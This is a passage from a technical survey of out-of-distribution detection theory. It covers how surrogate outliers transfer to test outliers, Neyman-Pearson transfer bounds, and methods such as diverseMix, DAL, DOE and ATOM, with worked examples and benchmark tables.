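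Training does not guarantee that a network will behave this way, because the loss does not depend on its outputs in regions with no ID data or surrogates.

Even a simple model can extrapolate badly. Suppose we train a logistic regression on ID inputs between −2 and 2 and surrogates between 1 and 2. Its estimated probability that $x$ is an outlier can only rise or only fall as $x$ increases, and with these data it rises. The model therefore flags an input at 100 but accepts one at −100 with near certainty, although both lie far outside the ID support.

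### The transfer exponent

Even when surrogates and test outliers share a best detector, a learner with a finite sample only approximates it. The transfer exponent $\rho$ describes how a small remaining error on surrogates translates into an error on test outliers.

Let $M_{\text{sur}}(h)$ and $M_{\text{test}}(h)$ be a detector's miss rates on surrogates and test outliers. Let $h_S$ be the best detector for the surrogates within the false-alarm limit $\alpha$. (If several are equally good, take the one that misses the most test outliers.) Then $\rho$ is a transfer exponent, with constant $C$, if

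$$\big[M_{\text{test}}(h)-M_{\text{test}}(h_S)\big]_+^{\,\rho}\;\le\; C\,\big[M_{\text{sur}}(h)-M_{\text{sur}}(h_S)\big]_+$$

for every detector $h$ in the class with a false-alarm rate of at most $\alpha+r$. Here $[u]_+$ is $u$ if $u$ is positive and zero otherwise, and $r$ is a small allowance for the fact that the learner can only estimate false-alarm rates. With $C=1$, a detector that misses one percentage point more surrogates than $h_S$ can miss at most one point more test outliers if $\rho=1$, ten points more if $\rho=2$, and 32 points more if $\rho=4$.

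Kalan and Kpotufe give an example in which $\rho$ can be any number from 1 upwards. ID inputs are normal around −1 with standard deviation 1, and test outliers are uniform between 0 and 1. Surrogates also lie between 0 and 1, but with density $\rho x^{\rho-1}$, so a larger $\rho$ means fewer of them near 0. Each detector flags the inputs from some $t$ up to 1. With a false-alarm limit of about 13.6%, $t=0$ is the best choice for both the surrogates and the test outliers.

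A detector with threshold $t>0$ misses a share $t$ of the test outliers but only $t^\rho$ of the surrogates. For $\rho=4$ and $t=0.3$, that is 30% of the test outliers and 0.8% of the surrogates. A sample of 100 surrogates has a 44% chance of containing none below 0.3, and then this detector makes no errors on the sample. The surrogates and test outliers have the same support and the same best detector, but few surrogates fall near the boundary at 0, where the learner needs them.

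The constant $C$ can matter as much as the exponent. The Gaussian example shows this for detectors that flag everything above a cut-off. With surrogates around 10 and test outliers around 3, the definition holds with $\rho=1$, the best possible exponent, but only if $C$ is about $6\times10^{14}$. Larger exponents allow smaller constants, but even $\rho=4$ requires a $C$ of about $8\times10^{10}$. The constants are so large because almost no surrogates fall near the best cut-off.

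### How many surrogates replace a true outlier

Suppose the learner has $n_S$ surrogates and $n_T$ true test outliers, where $n_T$ may be zero. Kalan and Kpotufe prove that, for any class of detectors with VC dimension $d\ge3$ and any false-alarm limit below 50%, no learner can guarantee an expected excess miss rate on test outliers below a constant times

$$\min\left\{\Delta+\left(\frac{d}{n_S}\right)^{1/(2\rho)},\ \left(\frac{d}{n_T}\right)^{1/2}\right\}.$$

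The guarantee would have to cover every problem with a transfer exponent of at most $\rho$ (with $C=1$) and a mismatch of at most $\Delta$. The mismatch is the miss rate of $h_S$ on test outliers minus the lowest miss rate possible within the false-alarm limit. This excess error remains even with unlimited surrogates. In the Gaussian example, it is 0 for test outliers around 3 and about 0.91 for test outliers around −3.

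The left-hand term is what surrogates can achieve and the right-hand term is what true outliers can achieve. With $\Delta=0$, $d=10$ and 100,000 surrogates, $d/n_S$ is 0.0001 and the terms compare as follows:

| $\rho$ | Surrogate term | True outliers that give the same value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 100,000 |
| 2 | 0.1 | 1,000 |
| 4 | 0.32 | 100 |

If $\rho=1$, a surrogate is as useful as a true outlier, but if $\rho=4$, a hundred true outliers are as useful as all 100,000 surrogates. A mismatch of 0.05 would add 0.05 to each surrogate term, and more surrogates could not remove it. True outliers have no such limit, and 4,000 of them already bring the right-hand term down to 0.05.

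A case with only three possible inputs shows where the exponent comes from. ID data fall on the first with probability $1-2\alpha$ and on each of the other two with probability $\alpha$, so the limit on false alarms lets a detector flag only one of these two. Test outliers fall on the two with probabilities $\frac12\pm\frac{\varepsilon}{2}$, and flagging the less likely one raises the miss rate by $\varepsilon$. The same input is more likely under the surrogates, but by a smaller margin, with probabilities $\frac12\pm\frac{\varepsilon^\rho}{2}$.

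The learner's task is like working out which way a coin is biased, which takes roughly one over the squared bias in tosses. For $\varepsilon=0.1$, true outliers split 55 to 45, and the learner needs on the order of 100 of them. For $\rho=2$, surrogates split 50.5 to 49.5, and it needs on the order of 10,000. For $\rho=4$, it needs on the order of 100 million. Using the full false-alarm allowance helped on the line, but it does not help here because both choices use it up exactly.

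This is a worst-case result, so a particular problem may be easier. *Distribution-Free Rates in Neyman-Pearson Classification* (2024) also shows that, without any surrogates, the error shrinks as one over the square root of the sample size for some classes of detectors and faster for others. In ordinary classification, no class with more than one classifier improves on the square-root rate in the worst case. For large networks, $d$ can easily exceed the number of surrogates, so the comparison between surrogates and true outliers is more informative than the numbers themselves.

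Unlike bounds that add a distance between the two outlier distributions, this one does not penalise surrogates merely for being different.

### Checking the surrogates against true outliers

$\rho$ and $\Delta$ are normally unknown, so one cannot tell which of the two terms is smaller. Kalan and Kpotufe's procedure trains one detector on surrogates and another on true test outliers, with the same false-alarm limit, then compares their miss rates on the true outliers. It keeps the surrogate-trained detector unless its miss rate exceeds the other's by more than a tolerance that shrinks roughly as $\sqrt{d/n_T}$.

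If the surrogate-trained detector is the better one, it will almost certainly pass this test. If it passes without being better, the tolerance limits how much worse it can be. The result therefore matches the minimax rate up to logarithmic factors.

The test requires true outliers. With $n_T=0$, surrogates may still lead to an excellent detector, but the data can't show whether they have. In the Gaussian example, the ID data and the surrogates around 10 have the same distributions whether the test outliers lie around 3 or −3. Without a true outlier, no learner limited to 5% false alarms can guarantee a miss rate below about 15% in both cases. One true outlier would almost always show which side the test outliers are on, and the learner could then reduce the miss rate to 8.8%.

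Adding more surrogates does not remove this uncertainty. *Reweighting for Transfer Classification* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion for ordinary classification, where the best boundary for the borrowed data may be tilted from the one the learner wants. Its method uses borrowed data to help fit a candidate classifier, then checks the classifier's decisions on data from the actual task.

### An algorithm that neural networks can use

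The 2023 procedure minimises the number of errors, which is intractable for most models. *Transfer Neyman-Pearson Algorithm for Outlier Detection* replaces error counts with a continuous loss that also penalises inputs by their distance from the boundary. It combines the two kinds of outlier instead of choosing between two separately trained detectors.

The method starts with detectors that meet the false-alarm limit on the sample, give or take a small allowance. From these, it keeps the ones whose loss on true outliers is close to the lowest achieved, and it picks the one with the lowest loss on surrogates. So the surrogates decide only among detectors that the true outliers cannot clearly tell apart. With probability at least $1-3\delta$, the excess loss on test outliers is at most

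$$\min\left\{c_\rho\left(\frac{\tilde C}{\sqrt{n_S}}\right)^{1/\rho}+4\Delta,\ \frac{4\tilde C}{\sqrt{n_T}}\right\},$$

where $\tilde C$ depends on the richness of the class, the loss and $\delta$, and $c_\rho$ plays the part of $C$. Here $\Delta$ measures the mismatch in terms of the new loss, against the best detector with a slightly looser false-alarm limit.

The right-hand term limits negative transfer, in which borrowed data make a detector worse. However poor the surrogates are, the error shrinks at the same rate as with true outliers alone. This doesn't rule out harm from surrogates, because the same reasoning gives a bound a quarter as large, $\tilde C/\sqrt{n_T}$, for training on true outliers alone.

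The guarantee also needs more data than the experiments used. For 85% confidence, $\tilde C$ is at least 5.4 times the largest possible loss, even for a very simple class. With 50 true outliers, the right-hand term is about three times the largest possible excess, so the bound guarantees nothing. It becomes informative only above about 470 true outliers, and richer classes need even more.

In practice, the algorithm trains several networks, each with a different weight on the surrogates, from 0 to 100. For each network, it adjusts the weight on ID data until the false-alarm rate is close to the limit. It then discards every network whose miss rate on the true outliers exceeds the lowest by more than $0.5/\sqrt{n_T}$. With 50 true outliers, a network can miss at most three more than the best one. Of the remaining networks, the algorithm picks the one that misses the fewest surrogates.

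The experiments used tables of numbers and small networks. In the climate data, the outliers were periods of heavy rain at one set of locations, and the surrogates were periods of heavy rain at others. Two of the climate tests used neighbouring clusters of locations in the ClimSim dataset, and one used NASA data from places as far apart as the United States and Africa. In the financial data, the outliers were people aged 36 or under who fell at least 90 days behind on a payment, and the surrogates were older people who did so. A synthetic test drew surrogates and true outliers from the same 15-dimensional Gaussian distribution.

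The table gives miss rates in percent, averaged over ten runs, with 50 true outliers, 2,500 surrogates and about 4,000 ID examples. The false-alarm limit was 10% for the financial data and 5% for the others. "Better of two" is an adaptation of the 2023 procedure.

| Method | ClimSim, first test | ClimSim, second test | NASA | Finance | Gaussian |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 algorithm | 26 | 18 | 37 | 57 | 45 |
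| True outliers only | 29 | 26 | 40 | 83 | 60 |
| Surrogates only | 40 | 22 | 70 | 83 | 42 |
| Both, pooled | 39 | 22 | 72 | 84 | 42 |
| Better of two | 30 | 23 | 40 | 82 | 60 |

The 2025 algorithm's protection against bad surrogates is clearest in the NASA test. Training on surrogates alone missed 70% of the true outliers, and pooling them with true outliers was no better, because the 2,500 surrogates far outnumbered the 50 true outliers. The algorithm missed 37%, slightly fewer than training on true outliers alone, but that difference is within the variation between runs, as is the one in the first ClimSim test.

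In the second ClimSim test, the algorithm beat both single-source methods by more than that variation. Its advantage stopped growing early as the number of surrogates increased, which is consistent with a mismatch $\Delta$ above zero. In the Gaussian test, which had no mismatch, surrogates alone came close to the theoretical optimum of about 39%. The algorithm did slightly worse than that but far better than training on 50 true outliers alone.

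The financial result is the most striking and the hardest to explain. Training on either kind of outlier alone gave a miss rate of 83%, little better than the 90% of a detector that flags inputs at random. Training on both lowered it to 57%. The theorem limits the error to the smaller of two terms, so it allows such a gain but does not predict it. The experiments also do not settle how well the method would work for large image classifiers, where detectors can differ in far more ways between the training outliers.

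### When the ID data differ too

All of this assumes that the learner has plenty of ID data from where it will use the detector. *Neyman-Pearson Classification under Both Null and Alternative Distributions Shift* (Kalan, Neugut and colleagues, 2025) drops this assumption. For example, a factory might have few photographs of its own normal products but many from another factory. A detector with a 5% false alarm rate on the other factory's products may have a much higher rate on the first factory's.

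The new procedure first finds the detectors that do well on the few local examples, both ID and outliers. Some of these will have met the false-alarm limit only by luck. To remove them, the procedure lowers the limit on the borrowed ID data as far as it can while at least one of the detectors still meets it, but never below $\alpha$. Among the remaining detectors, it looks for one whose miss rate is close to the lowest on both the local and the borrowed outliers. If there is none, it relies on the local outliers.

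Kalan and colleagues prove that the false-alarm rate stays within a small allowance of the limit, and that the excess loss on outliers is at most a constant times the bound for local data alone. If the borrowed data are informative, both bounds can improve. However, the proof requires a large local sample, with at least 15,000 ID examples for a false-alarm limit of 10% and 80% confidence. They also prove that the computation takes polynomial time if the loss is convex in the model's parameters, as it is for linear classifiers with a standard loss.

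The experiments fall outside both sets of conditions because they used networks with two hidden layers and only 40 local ID examples. They again concerned heavy rain, with 50 to 950 borrowed examples of each kind. When the other location was informative, the procedure missed less heavy rain than training on local data alone and kept false alarms closer to the 10% limit. When the other location was uninformative, training on borrowed data alone missed much more heavy rain, while the procedure did about as well as local training. Even here, the learner had 40 labelled outliers from the location where it would use the detector.

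## Error bounds that include the gap between outlier distributions

The transfer exponent compares surrogates and test outliers only through detectors' miss rates. Several bounds for deep detectors are coarser. They measure how far apart the two outlier distributions are and add that gap to the error:

$$\text{test error}\;\le\;\text{training error}+\text{complexity term}+\text{gap between surrogates and test outliers}.$$

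### A bound from total variation distance

A detector accepts some set of inputs $A$, and its miss rate is the share of outliers that fall in $A$. The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any one set:

$$\mathrm{TV}(P,Q)=\sup_A |P(A)-Q(A)|.$$

The accepted set is one of the sets in this comparison, so the miss rates on surrogates and on test outliers differ by at most the total variation distance. By the earlier two-class guarantee, the miss rate on surrogates is also within $e_n$ of its value on the training sample. Together these give

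$$M_{\text{test}}(h)\le \hat M_{\text{sur}}(h)+e_n+\mathrm{TV}(P_{\text{sur}},P_{\text{test}}).$$

As before, the false-alarm rate depends only on ID data, so it needs no gap term.

The form of these bounds comes from domain adaptation, which studies classifiers trained on one distribution and used on another. In 2006, Ben-David and colleagues introduced a smaller measure of the gap that compares the distributions only on sets that the chosen class of classifiers can produce. A learner can estimate this measure from unlabelled samples of both distributions. Such samples are usually available in domain adaptation, but a learner with only surrogate outliers has no sample of the test outliers.

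The earlier Gaussian example shows how loose the bound can be. ID inputs lie around 0, and the detector flags everything above 1.645:

| Surrogates around | Test outliers around | Total variation | Miss rate on surrogates | Bound on test miss rate | True test miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 0.38 | 36% | 74% | 9% |
| 10 | 3 | 0.9995 | almost 0 | 99.95% | 9% |
| 2 | −3 | 0.99 | 36% | over 100% | almost 100% |

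The gap is larger in the second row than in the third, although the detector works well in the second and fails completely in the third. Ben-David and colleagues' refinement does not help here, because the gap is still 0.9995 when the comparison includes only cut-offs. A cut-off at 6.5 accepts 99.98% of outliers around 3 but only 0.02% of those around 10.

For images, the total variation distance between surrogate and test outliers is probably close to 1 in most benchmarks. If a network can distinguish the two with a 2% error rate on each, the distance is at least 0.96. A network should easily be able to distinguish house numbers from general web photographs that accurately.

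### A bound for diverse surrogates

Yao, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection with Diversification (Provably)*, use a gap term that depends on which detectors training could return. Let $p_{\text{train}}$ be the density of the training mixture of ID data and surrogates, and $p_{\text{test}}$ the density of the test mixture of ID data and test outliers. Let $\mathcal H_S$ be the set of detectors with the lowest possible error on the training mixture, let $h_S$ be one of them, and let $h_T$ be a detector with the lowest error on the test mixture. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the test error of any detector $h$ is at most

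$$\hat\epsilon(h)+\int |p_{\text{test}}-p_{\text{train}}|\,|h-h_S|\,dx+\sup_{h'\in\mathcal H_S} D(h',h_T)+\mathcal R(\mathcal H)+\sqrt{\frac{\log(1/\delta)}{2N}}+\beta.$$

The first term is the error on the $N$ training examples. The second, the "reducible error", measures how far $h$ is from an ideal detector for the training mixture, and Yao and colleagues expect good training to remove it. The third is the gap. $D(h',h_T)$ is the share of test inputs on which $h'$ and $h_T$ disagree, so the gap is the largest disagreement that could result if training returned a detector that is ideal for the surrogates.

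$\mathcal R(\mathcal H)$ is the Rademacher complexity. The square-root term is small, about 0.004 for 100,000 examples and 95% confidence. The last term, $\beta$, is four times the lowest test error that any detector in the class can achieve, so $\beta$ alone is 1 if the best detector gets a quarter of test inputs wrong.

In the simplest case, ID data and outliers never overlap and the class contains every detector. A detector in $\mathcal H_S$ is then right wherever ID data or surrogates can fall and may do anything elsewhere. The worst such detector accepts everything elsewhere, so the gap equals the share of test inputs that are outliers outside the surrogates' support. If half of test inputs are outliers and 40% of those lie outside that support, the gap is 0.2. The gap therefore measures coverage in the support sense and does not depend on how common surrogates are at each point in their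 support.

The argument for diversity follows from the definition of $\mathcal H_S$. Adding new kinds of outlier while keeping all the old ones cannot add detectors to $\mathcal H_S$, because any detector that is ideal for the wider set is also ideal for the narrower one. The gap is a worst case over $\mathcal H_S$, so it cannot grow.

This needs several assumptions:

- The surrogates, including the new ones, must all come from the region where real outliers lie, and none may look like ID data.
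- One detector must be ideal for all the kinds of outlier at once.
- Training must succeed equally well with both sets, so that the other terms stay the same.

Yao and colleagues justify the second assumption by using networks of limited width but unlimited depth, which can approximate any function. That flexibility also lets the networks fit random labels, which makes the complexity term too large for the bound to be useful.

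Even if all the assumptions hold, the theorem compares only upper bounds, so, as with AOE, the true error could still be higher with the wider set.

### Added outliers that do not help

This can happen when some surrogate outliers are irrelevant. Suppose test outliers are spread evenly over 1,000 cells that contain no ID data, and a learner flags only cells that contain a surrogate. If 2,000 surrogates are spread at random over the same cells, the learner misses about 14% of test outliers. If they are instead spread at random over these cells and 9,000 others that contain no test outliers, it misses about 82%.

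The wider set is more diverse by Yao and colleagues' definition, and the gap is zero in both cases because surrogates can reach every relevant cell. The wider set does worse because its reducible error is larger, and this error is assumed to be negligible in the argument. With 20,000 surrogates the miss rate would return to 14%, so the added outliers do harm only when the number of surrogates is fixed. If test outliers could come from any of the 10,000 cells, a detector trained on the wider set would miss 82% of them, compared with 91% for the narrower set.

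When surrogate outliers overlap ID data, they can cause errors that more training data cannot fix. Suppose half the training inputs are ID images, spread evenly over the ten CIFAR-10 classes, so that ID trucks make up 5% of training inputs. If a fifth of the surrogates are also photographs of trucks, they make up another 10% of training inputs, and the detector with the lowest training error flags every truck. Its false-alarm rate is 10%, because a tenth of ID images are trucks, and adding more data from the same mixture makes this outcome more certain.

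The second assumption fails whenever ID data and outliers overlap so much that detecting more outliers of one kind means missing more of another, as with the earlier surrogates on both sides of the ID data.

### diverseMix

Collecting varied outliers is expensive, so Yao and colleagues manufacture variety by blending pairs of surrogates. Their method, diverseMix, builds on mixup, an older technique that averages two training images pixel by pixel:

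$$\hat x=\omega x_i+(1-\omega)x_j.$$

Ordinary mixup draws the weight $\omega$ at random without looking at the images. diverseMix first computes the current network's OOD scores for both surrogates and sets

$$\hat s_i=\frac{e^{s(x_i)/T}}{e^{s(x_i)/T}+e^{s(x_j)/T}}.$$

It then draws $\omega$ from a beta distribution with mean $\hat s_i$, so the surrogate that the network scores as more ID contributes more to the blend. That surrogate is presumably more useful for training. With the temperature $T=10$ used for CIFAR, a surrogate whose score is 11 points higher contributes 75% of the blend on average.

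The theoretical case for blending assumes that a sufficiently even mixture of two kinds of outlier belongs to neither kind. If so, blends extend the surrogates' support, and the diversity theorem applies. However, the blend must also be an outlier. Suppose the ID data lie around 0 on a line, with surrogates around 10 and −10. An even blend of the surrogates then lands in the middle of the ID data. Blended photographs are less likely to have this problem, since they rarely look like ID images. But few test outliers look like blended photographs either, so blends may add little of the support that the gap term measures.

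The experiments are more encouraging. The table gives the mean FPR95 in percent over six test sets, with downsampled ImageNet photographs as surrogates:

| Change to the surrogates | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.4 | 16.3 |
| Random noise | 6.7 | 19.9 |
| Blanking out patches | 7.2 | 19.1 |
| Pasting in patches of another surrogate | 5.8 | 16.0 |
| Ordinary mixup | 4.0 | 12.6 |
| diverseMix | 1.9 | 8.5 |

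Yao and colleagues attribute the gains to new semantic content, which noise and blanking do not add. But pasting patches also combines the content of two images, and it hardly changed the results. They also report two conflicting sets of figures for random colour changes, which do not alter the content. The CIFAR-100 miss rate rises to 24.4% in one set and falls to 14.5% in the other. On ImageNet-200, diverseMix missed 49% of far-OOD images, compared with 55% for plain OE, but it was no better on near-OOD images, missing 60% compared with 59%.

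In another experiment, with CIFAR-100 as ID data, Yao and colleagues varied the surrogates' diversity directly. They first kept all 1,000 ImageNet classes and cut the number of images from about 1.28 million to about 128,000, and performance stayed fairly stable. They then reduced the classes from 1,000 to 100 while keeping the number of images the same, and every method got clearly worse.

This is good evidence that variety matters more than quantity at this scale. It does not isolate the effect of the gap term, because a larger set of classes is also more likely to include some that closely resemble CIFAR-100 images, and these classes help place the decision boundary. The experiment also did not add classes chosen to be irrelevant.

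### Training against the worst nearby distribution

Wang and colleagues measure the gap with the Wasserstein distance $W$. If each distribution is a pile of sand, $W$ is the smallest average distance that the grains must travel to turn one pile into the other. Unlike total variation, $W$ distinguishes between non-overlapping piles that are close together and those that are far apart.

Suppose that moving an input by a distance $c$ changes its OE loss by at most $Lc$. Turning surrogates into test outliers then changes the average loss by at most $L\,W(P_{\text{sur}},P_{\text{test}})$. Let $R(w)$ be the ID risk of a network with weights $w$ plus $\lambda$ times its risk on test outliers. For the weights $\hat w$ that ordinary OE finds, with high probability,

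$$R(\hat w)\le \min_w\big[R_{\text{in}}(w)+\lambda R_{\text{sur}}(w)\big]+\lambda L\,W(P_{\text{sur}},P_{\text{test}})+\text{sampling error}.$$

These risks are average losses and can exceed 1, so the bound needs a different standard of usefulness. Suppose an ID image and a surrogate are a distance $\delta$ apart, and the OE loss is higher by $g$ on the ID image. Then $L$ is at least $g/\delta$, so $L\,W$ is at least $gW/\delta$. If $W$ exceeds $\delta$, the bound cannot rule out that the network is as confident on test outliers as on that ID image. The bound is therefore informative only if test outliers are closer to the surrogates than the surrogates are to the ID data. Near-OOD surrogates are otherwise desirable, but they make $\delta$ small, so this condition is harder to meet.

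The distance also does not measure direction. The Wasserstein distances in the Gaussian table are 1, 7 and 5, so the gap is again smaller in the case where the detector fails than in one where it works.

Wang and colleagues' method, distributional-augmented OOD learning (DAL), tries to shrink the gap by training on the hardest distribution near the surrogates. Its objective is

$$\min_w\Big[\hat R_{\text{in}}(w)+\lambda\sup_{P':\,W(P',\hat P_{\text{sur}})\le r}\mathbb E_{x\sim P'}\,\ell_{\text{OE}}(w;x)\Big].$$

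The distributions within distance $r$ of the surrogates form a Wasserstein ball of radius $r$. The radius limits the average movement, so a ball with $r=1$ includes a distribution made by moving a tenth of the surrogates by 10 units and leaving the rest in place.

Searching over all distributions is impractical, but a duality theorem turns the inner problem into a separate search for each of the $m$ surrogates $x_i$:

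$$\inf_{\gamma\ge0}\Big\{\gamma r+\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^m\sup_{x'}\big[\ell_{\text{OE}}(w;x')-\gamma\,c(x',x_i)\big]\Big\}.$$

Here $c$ is the distance between two inputs, and $\gamma$ sets how heavily movement is penalized. DAL moves each surrogate to the point where its loss minus the movement penalty is highest, then trains the network to be uncertain there.

For the weights that minimise DAL's objective, the bound becomes

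$$R(\hat w)\le\min_w R_r(w)+\lambda L\max\{W(P_{\text{sur}},P_{\text{test}})-r,\,0\}+\text{sampling error},$$

where $R_r$ is the ID risk plus $\lambda$ times the worst outlier risk in the ball. A larger radius shrinks the gap term but raises the first term. Leaving sampling error aside, the trade is never a bad one until the ball reaches the test outliers, because each unit of radius lowers the gap term by $\lambda L$ and raises the first term by at most as much. Beyond that point, a larger radius can only weaken the bound.

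If the test outliers lie outside the ball, the bound still includes a penalty for the remaining distance, which may be too large for the bound to be useful. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the ball may miss real outliers and that the bound may not be tight.

The ball cannot be enlarged to include every plausible outlier, because it would eventually include the ID data. With surrogates around 10 and ID data around 0, a radius of 10 lets the search turn all surrogates into ID inputs, and even a radius of 1 lets it turn a tenth of them. The network would then have to be both accurate and maximally uncertain on the same inputs. Test outliers around −3 are 13 units from these surrogates, so any ball large enough to include them also includes the ID distribution.

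### What the DAL experiments test

In practice, DAL moves a surrogate's features, the numbers that the network's final layer receives, instead of its pixels. This takes less computation, but the bound then concerns distances between features, which change as the network trains. DAL also caps the penalty $\gamma$, so the search can exceed the radius.

With 80 Million Tiny Images as surrogates, DAL had a lower mean FPR95 than OE, at 2.7% against 4.7% on CIFAR-10 and 29.7% against 43.1% on CIFAR-100. Part of this gain came from longer training, since DAL ran for 50 epochs and OE for 10. With 50 epochs, OE reached 3.1% and 37.4%, which leaves DAL a substantial gain of 7.7 points on CIFAR-100. The CIFAR-100 gain over the 10-epoch OE was uneven across test sets. FPR95 fell from 47% to 19% on house numbers but only from 54% to 49% on photographs of places.

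The search itself appears to help. With random noise and no search, DAL missed 36.5% on CIFAR-100, about the same as OE with equal training. Ten search steps cut this to 30.4%. But 100 steps, which should come closer to the worst case the theorem assumes, gave 33.1%.

The radius had surprisingly little effect over a thousandfold range. On CIFAR-10, with the other settings at their defaults, the detector missed 2.9% of test outliers at a radius of 0.01 and 2.6% at a radius of 10. At 100, training collapsed and the detector missed 95%, as a random one would. The collapse fits the theory's implication that too large a radius is harmful, but the similar results at smaller radii give little evidence that DAL works by closing a measured distance to the test outliers.

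### DOE and W-DOE

An earlier method searches over changes to the network instead of changes to the surrogates. Wang, Ye and colleagues (2023), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Implicit Outlier Transformation*, call it distributional-agnostic outlier exposure (DOE). It relies on the fact that changing a layer's weights can have the same effect as changing its inputs. If a layer multiplies its input $z$ by a matrix $V$, then

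$$V(I+A)\,z=V\,(z+Az),$$

so perturbing the weights by $VA$ is equivalent to feeding the original layer a transformed input. Over many layers, a small set of perturbations can produce complicated transformations of the surrogates, and DOE never has to construct the new images.

DOE looks for the perturbation with the largest "regret", which is the network's loss on the transformed outliers minus the lowest loss that any network could achieve on them. As regret is defined, the subtracted term is the same for every perturbation, because a network that gives every input uniform probabilities achieves the lowest possible OE loss on any distribution. Subtracting it therefore doesn't keep DOE from focusing on outliers that no network could handle, which is its purpose. Any difference from ordinary worst-case loss must come from DOE's approximation, which estimates regret from the size of a gradient.

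DOE also assumes that the transformed surrogates are still outliers. The paper treats this as reasonable because nothing in the objective pulls them towards ID data. But the search favours inputs on which the network is confident, and ID inputs are the clearest example of such inputs. The theory shows that perturbations can change the outlier distribution, but it does not bound the error on test outliers.

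With Tiny ImageNet as the surrogate outliers, DOE reduced mean FPR95 on CIFAR-100 from OE's 45.7% to 25.4%. Randomly perturbing the weights, without searching for a worst case, reduced it to about 32.5%, which is nearly two thirds of the improvement. DOE's advantage was much smaller in the DAL experiments, which used the same type of network but different surrogates. There, DOE reached 41.0% and OE 43.1%.

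*W-DOE* combines DOE's weight perturbations with a Wasserstein constraint like DAL's. Wang, Han and colleagues added the constraint because they found that DOE's unconstrained search made training unstable. Unlike DOE, W-DOE has a proven guarantee for test outliers, in which wider coverage around the surrogates reduces the estimation error. W-DOE's average FPR95 was lower than OE's by 8.3 points on CIFAR-10, 20.3 on CIFAR-100 and 24.6 on ImageNet. DOE's reported reductions relative to OE were 7.3, 20.3 and 14.0 points, so the two methods differ most clearly on ImageNet.

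### Bounds as guides to design

Nobody can compute these gap terms before deployment, because they all depend on the test outliers. Someone who had a sample of test outliers would have little use for the gap, because they could measure a detector's miss rate directly. A sample of 1,000 would give the miss rate to within about three percentage points, whereas estimating a Wasserstein distance between image distributions can take a number of samples that grows exponentially with the dimension.

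The choice of DAL's radius shows the practical difficulty. Wang and colleagues chose a radius of 10 using validation outliers held out from the surrogate dataset. Apart from sampling error, these are at distance zero from the training surrogates, so the bound gives no reason to prefer a radius above 0.01, the smallest they tried. If the larger radius does help on held-out surrogates, the benefit must come from something other than the gap term, such as a general regularising effect.

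The bounds are justified by their use in designing methods. According to Yao and colleagues, their bound identifies diversity as something a developer can improve without knowing the test outliers. DAL argues that an explicit set of distributions makes it possible to analyse how the radius affects unseen outliers, which DOE's looser constraint did not allow. W-DOE is perhaps the best example, since it uses its analysis to explain DOE's instability and then changes the method accordingly.

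A loose bound can be a good guide if shrinking its gap term usually lowers the true error. The experiment with ImageNet classes supports this for diversity, at least among natural photographs. The evidence is weaker for the Wasserstein distance because the DAL experiments vary the radius and the search but not the distance between surrogates and test outliers. A direct test would be to train the same detector on surrogates at several measured distances from a test set and check whether its miss rate rises with the distance.

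## Choosing and generating outliers

A developer who cannot obtain surrogate outliers that match the test outliers can still choose which surrogates to train on, or generate new ones. One approach focuses on outliers that closely resemble ID data, because they help most in placing the decision boundary. Another spreads artificial outliers across regions that no real surrogates cover.

### Picking the hardest outliers

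Most random web images are so unlike CIFAR photographs that even a half-trained detector flags them, so training on more of them helps little. *ATOM* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2020) therefore uses the network to score 400,000 random surrogates before each pass through the training data. The method sorts them from hardest to easiest, skips the hardest fraction $q$ and trains on the next 100,000. It also makes small adversarial changes to some of the chosen outliers.

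The selection helps even without its adversarial part. Adversarial training on random outliers gave a mean FPR95 of 2.7% on CIFAR-10 and 51.5% on CIFAR-100, and choosing the outliers lowered these to 1.7% and 32.3%.

The hardest outliers are not always the best ones, as the mean FPR95 for different values of $q$ shows (in percent, with 80 Million Tiny Images as surrogates):

| Fraction skipped ($q$) | House numbers as ID data | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
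|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | 2.2 | 44.4 |
| 0.125 | 1.3 | 1.7 | 26.9 |
| 0.25 | 1.4 | 2.3 | 32.4 |
| 0.5 | 2.1 | 4.0 | 32.3 |
| 0.75 | 2.9 | 5.4 | 38.6 |

For house numbers, skipping none of the hardest outliers ($q=0$) works best. For CIFAR, the hardest outliers include near-duplicates of in-distribution images, and training on those as outliers harms detection. When the surrogate outliers were downsampled ImageNet photographs, which include far fewer near-duplicates, $q=0$ was best for all three datasets. The best $q$ is also hard to choose in advance. Chen and colleagues used validation outliers to choose $q=0.5$ for CIFAR-100, but $q=0.125$ did better on the test outliers.

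### A ball around the ID data

Their theory assumes that ID inputs follow a normal distribution in $d$ dimensions, with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ in every direction, so most of them lie about $\sigma\sqrt d$ from $\mu$. A detector accepts everything inside some ball. Leaving aside adversarial changes, test outliers may follow any distribution that rarely produces points within $\sigma\sqrt d+\sigma\gamma$ of $\mu$, where $\gamma$ sets the width of the gap between typical ID inputs and most outliers.

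To find a good ball, the learner has to locate $\mu$ to within roughly $\gamma\sigma$. From ID data alone, this takes on the order of $d/\gamma^2$ samples. Chen and colleagues prove that about $d/\gamma^4$ are enough if the learner also has many surrogates on a sphere around the ID data. The surrogates help locate $\mu$ because a ball slightly smaller than that sphere contains none of them if its centre is right, but contains some if its centre is far enough off.

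Reducing the number of ID samples can take a very large number of surrogates. In the paper's example, $\gamma$ grows like $d^{1/8}$. With $d=10{,}000$, ignoring constants and logarithms, the learner needs 100 ID samples instead of 1,000. But the sufficient number of surrogates grows like $e^{C\gamma^4}$, which is about $10^{43}$ here if $C=1$. In high dimensions, only a tiny share of the sphere lies far out in any given direction, so a surrogate that exposes a particular error is extremely rare.

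If the surrogates cover the sphere perfectly evenly, the learner can average them to find the centre. It then needs about $d/(\nu^2\gamma^2)$ surrogates, where $\nu$ is the share of the pool that lies on the sphere. With $\nu=0.1$, that is 100,000 surrogates to save 900 ID samples. This can still be worthwhile when ID data need expensive labels and surrogates are free.

The rest of the pool consists of far-off outliers and some ID inputs included by mistake. The learner removes both by keeping only surrogates within a certain range of distances from its first estimate of the centre, much as skipping a fraction $q$ removes near-duplicates. However, it cannot compensate for missing surrogates on part of the sphere. The theorem requires surrogates to cover the whole decision boundary, with a density of at least some fraction $\eta$ of the uniform density everywhere on the sphere. The required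 sample size goes to infinity as $\eta$ goes to zero.

### Posterior sampling

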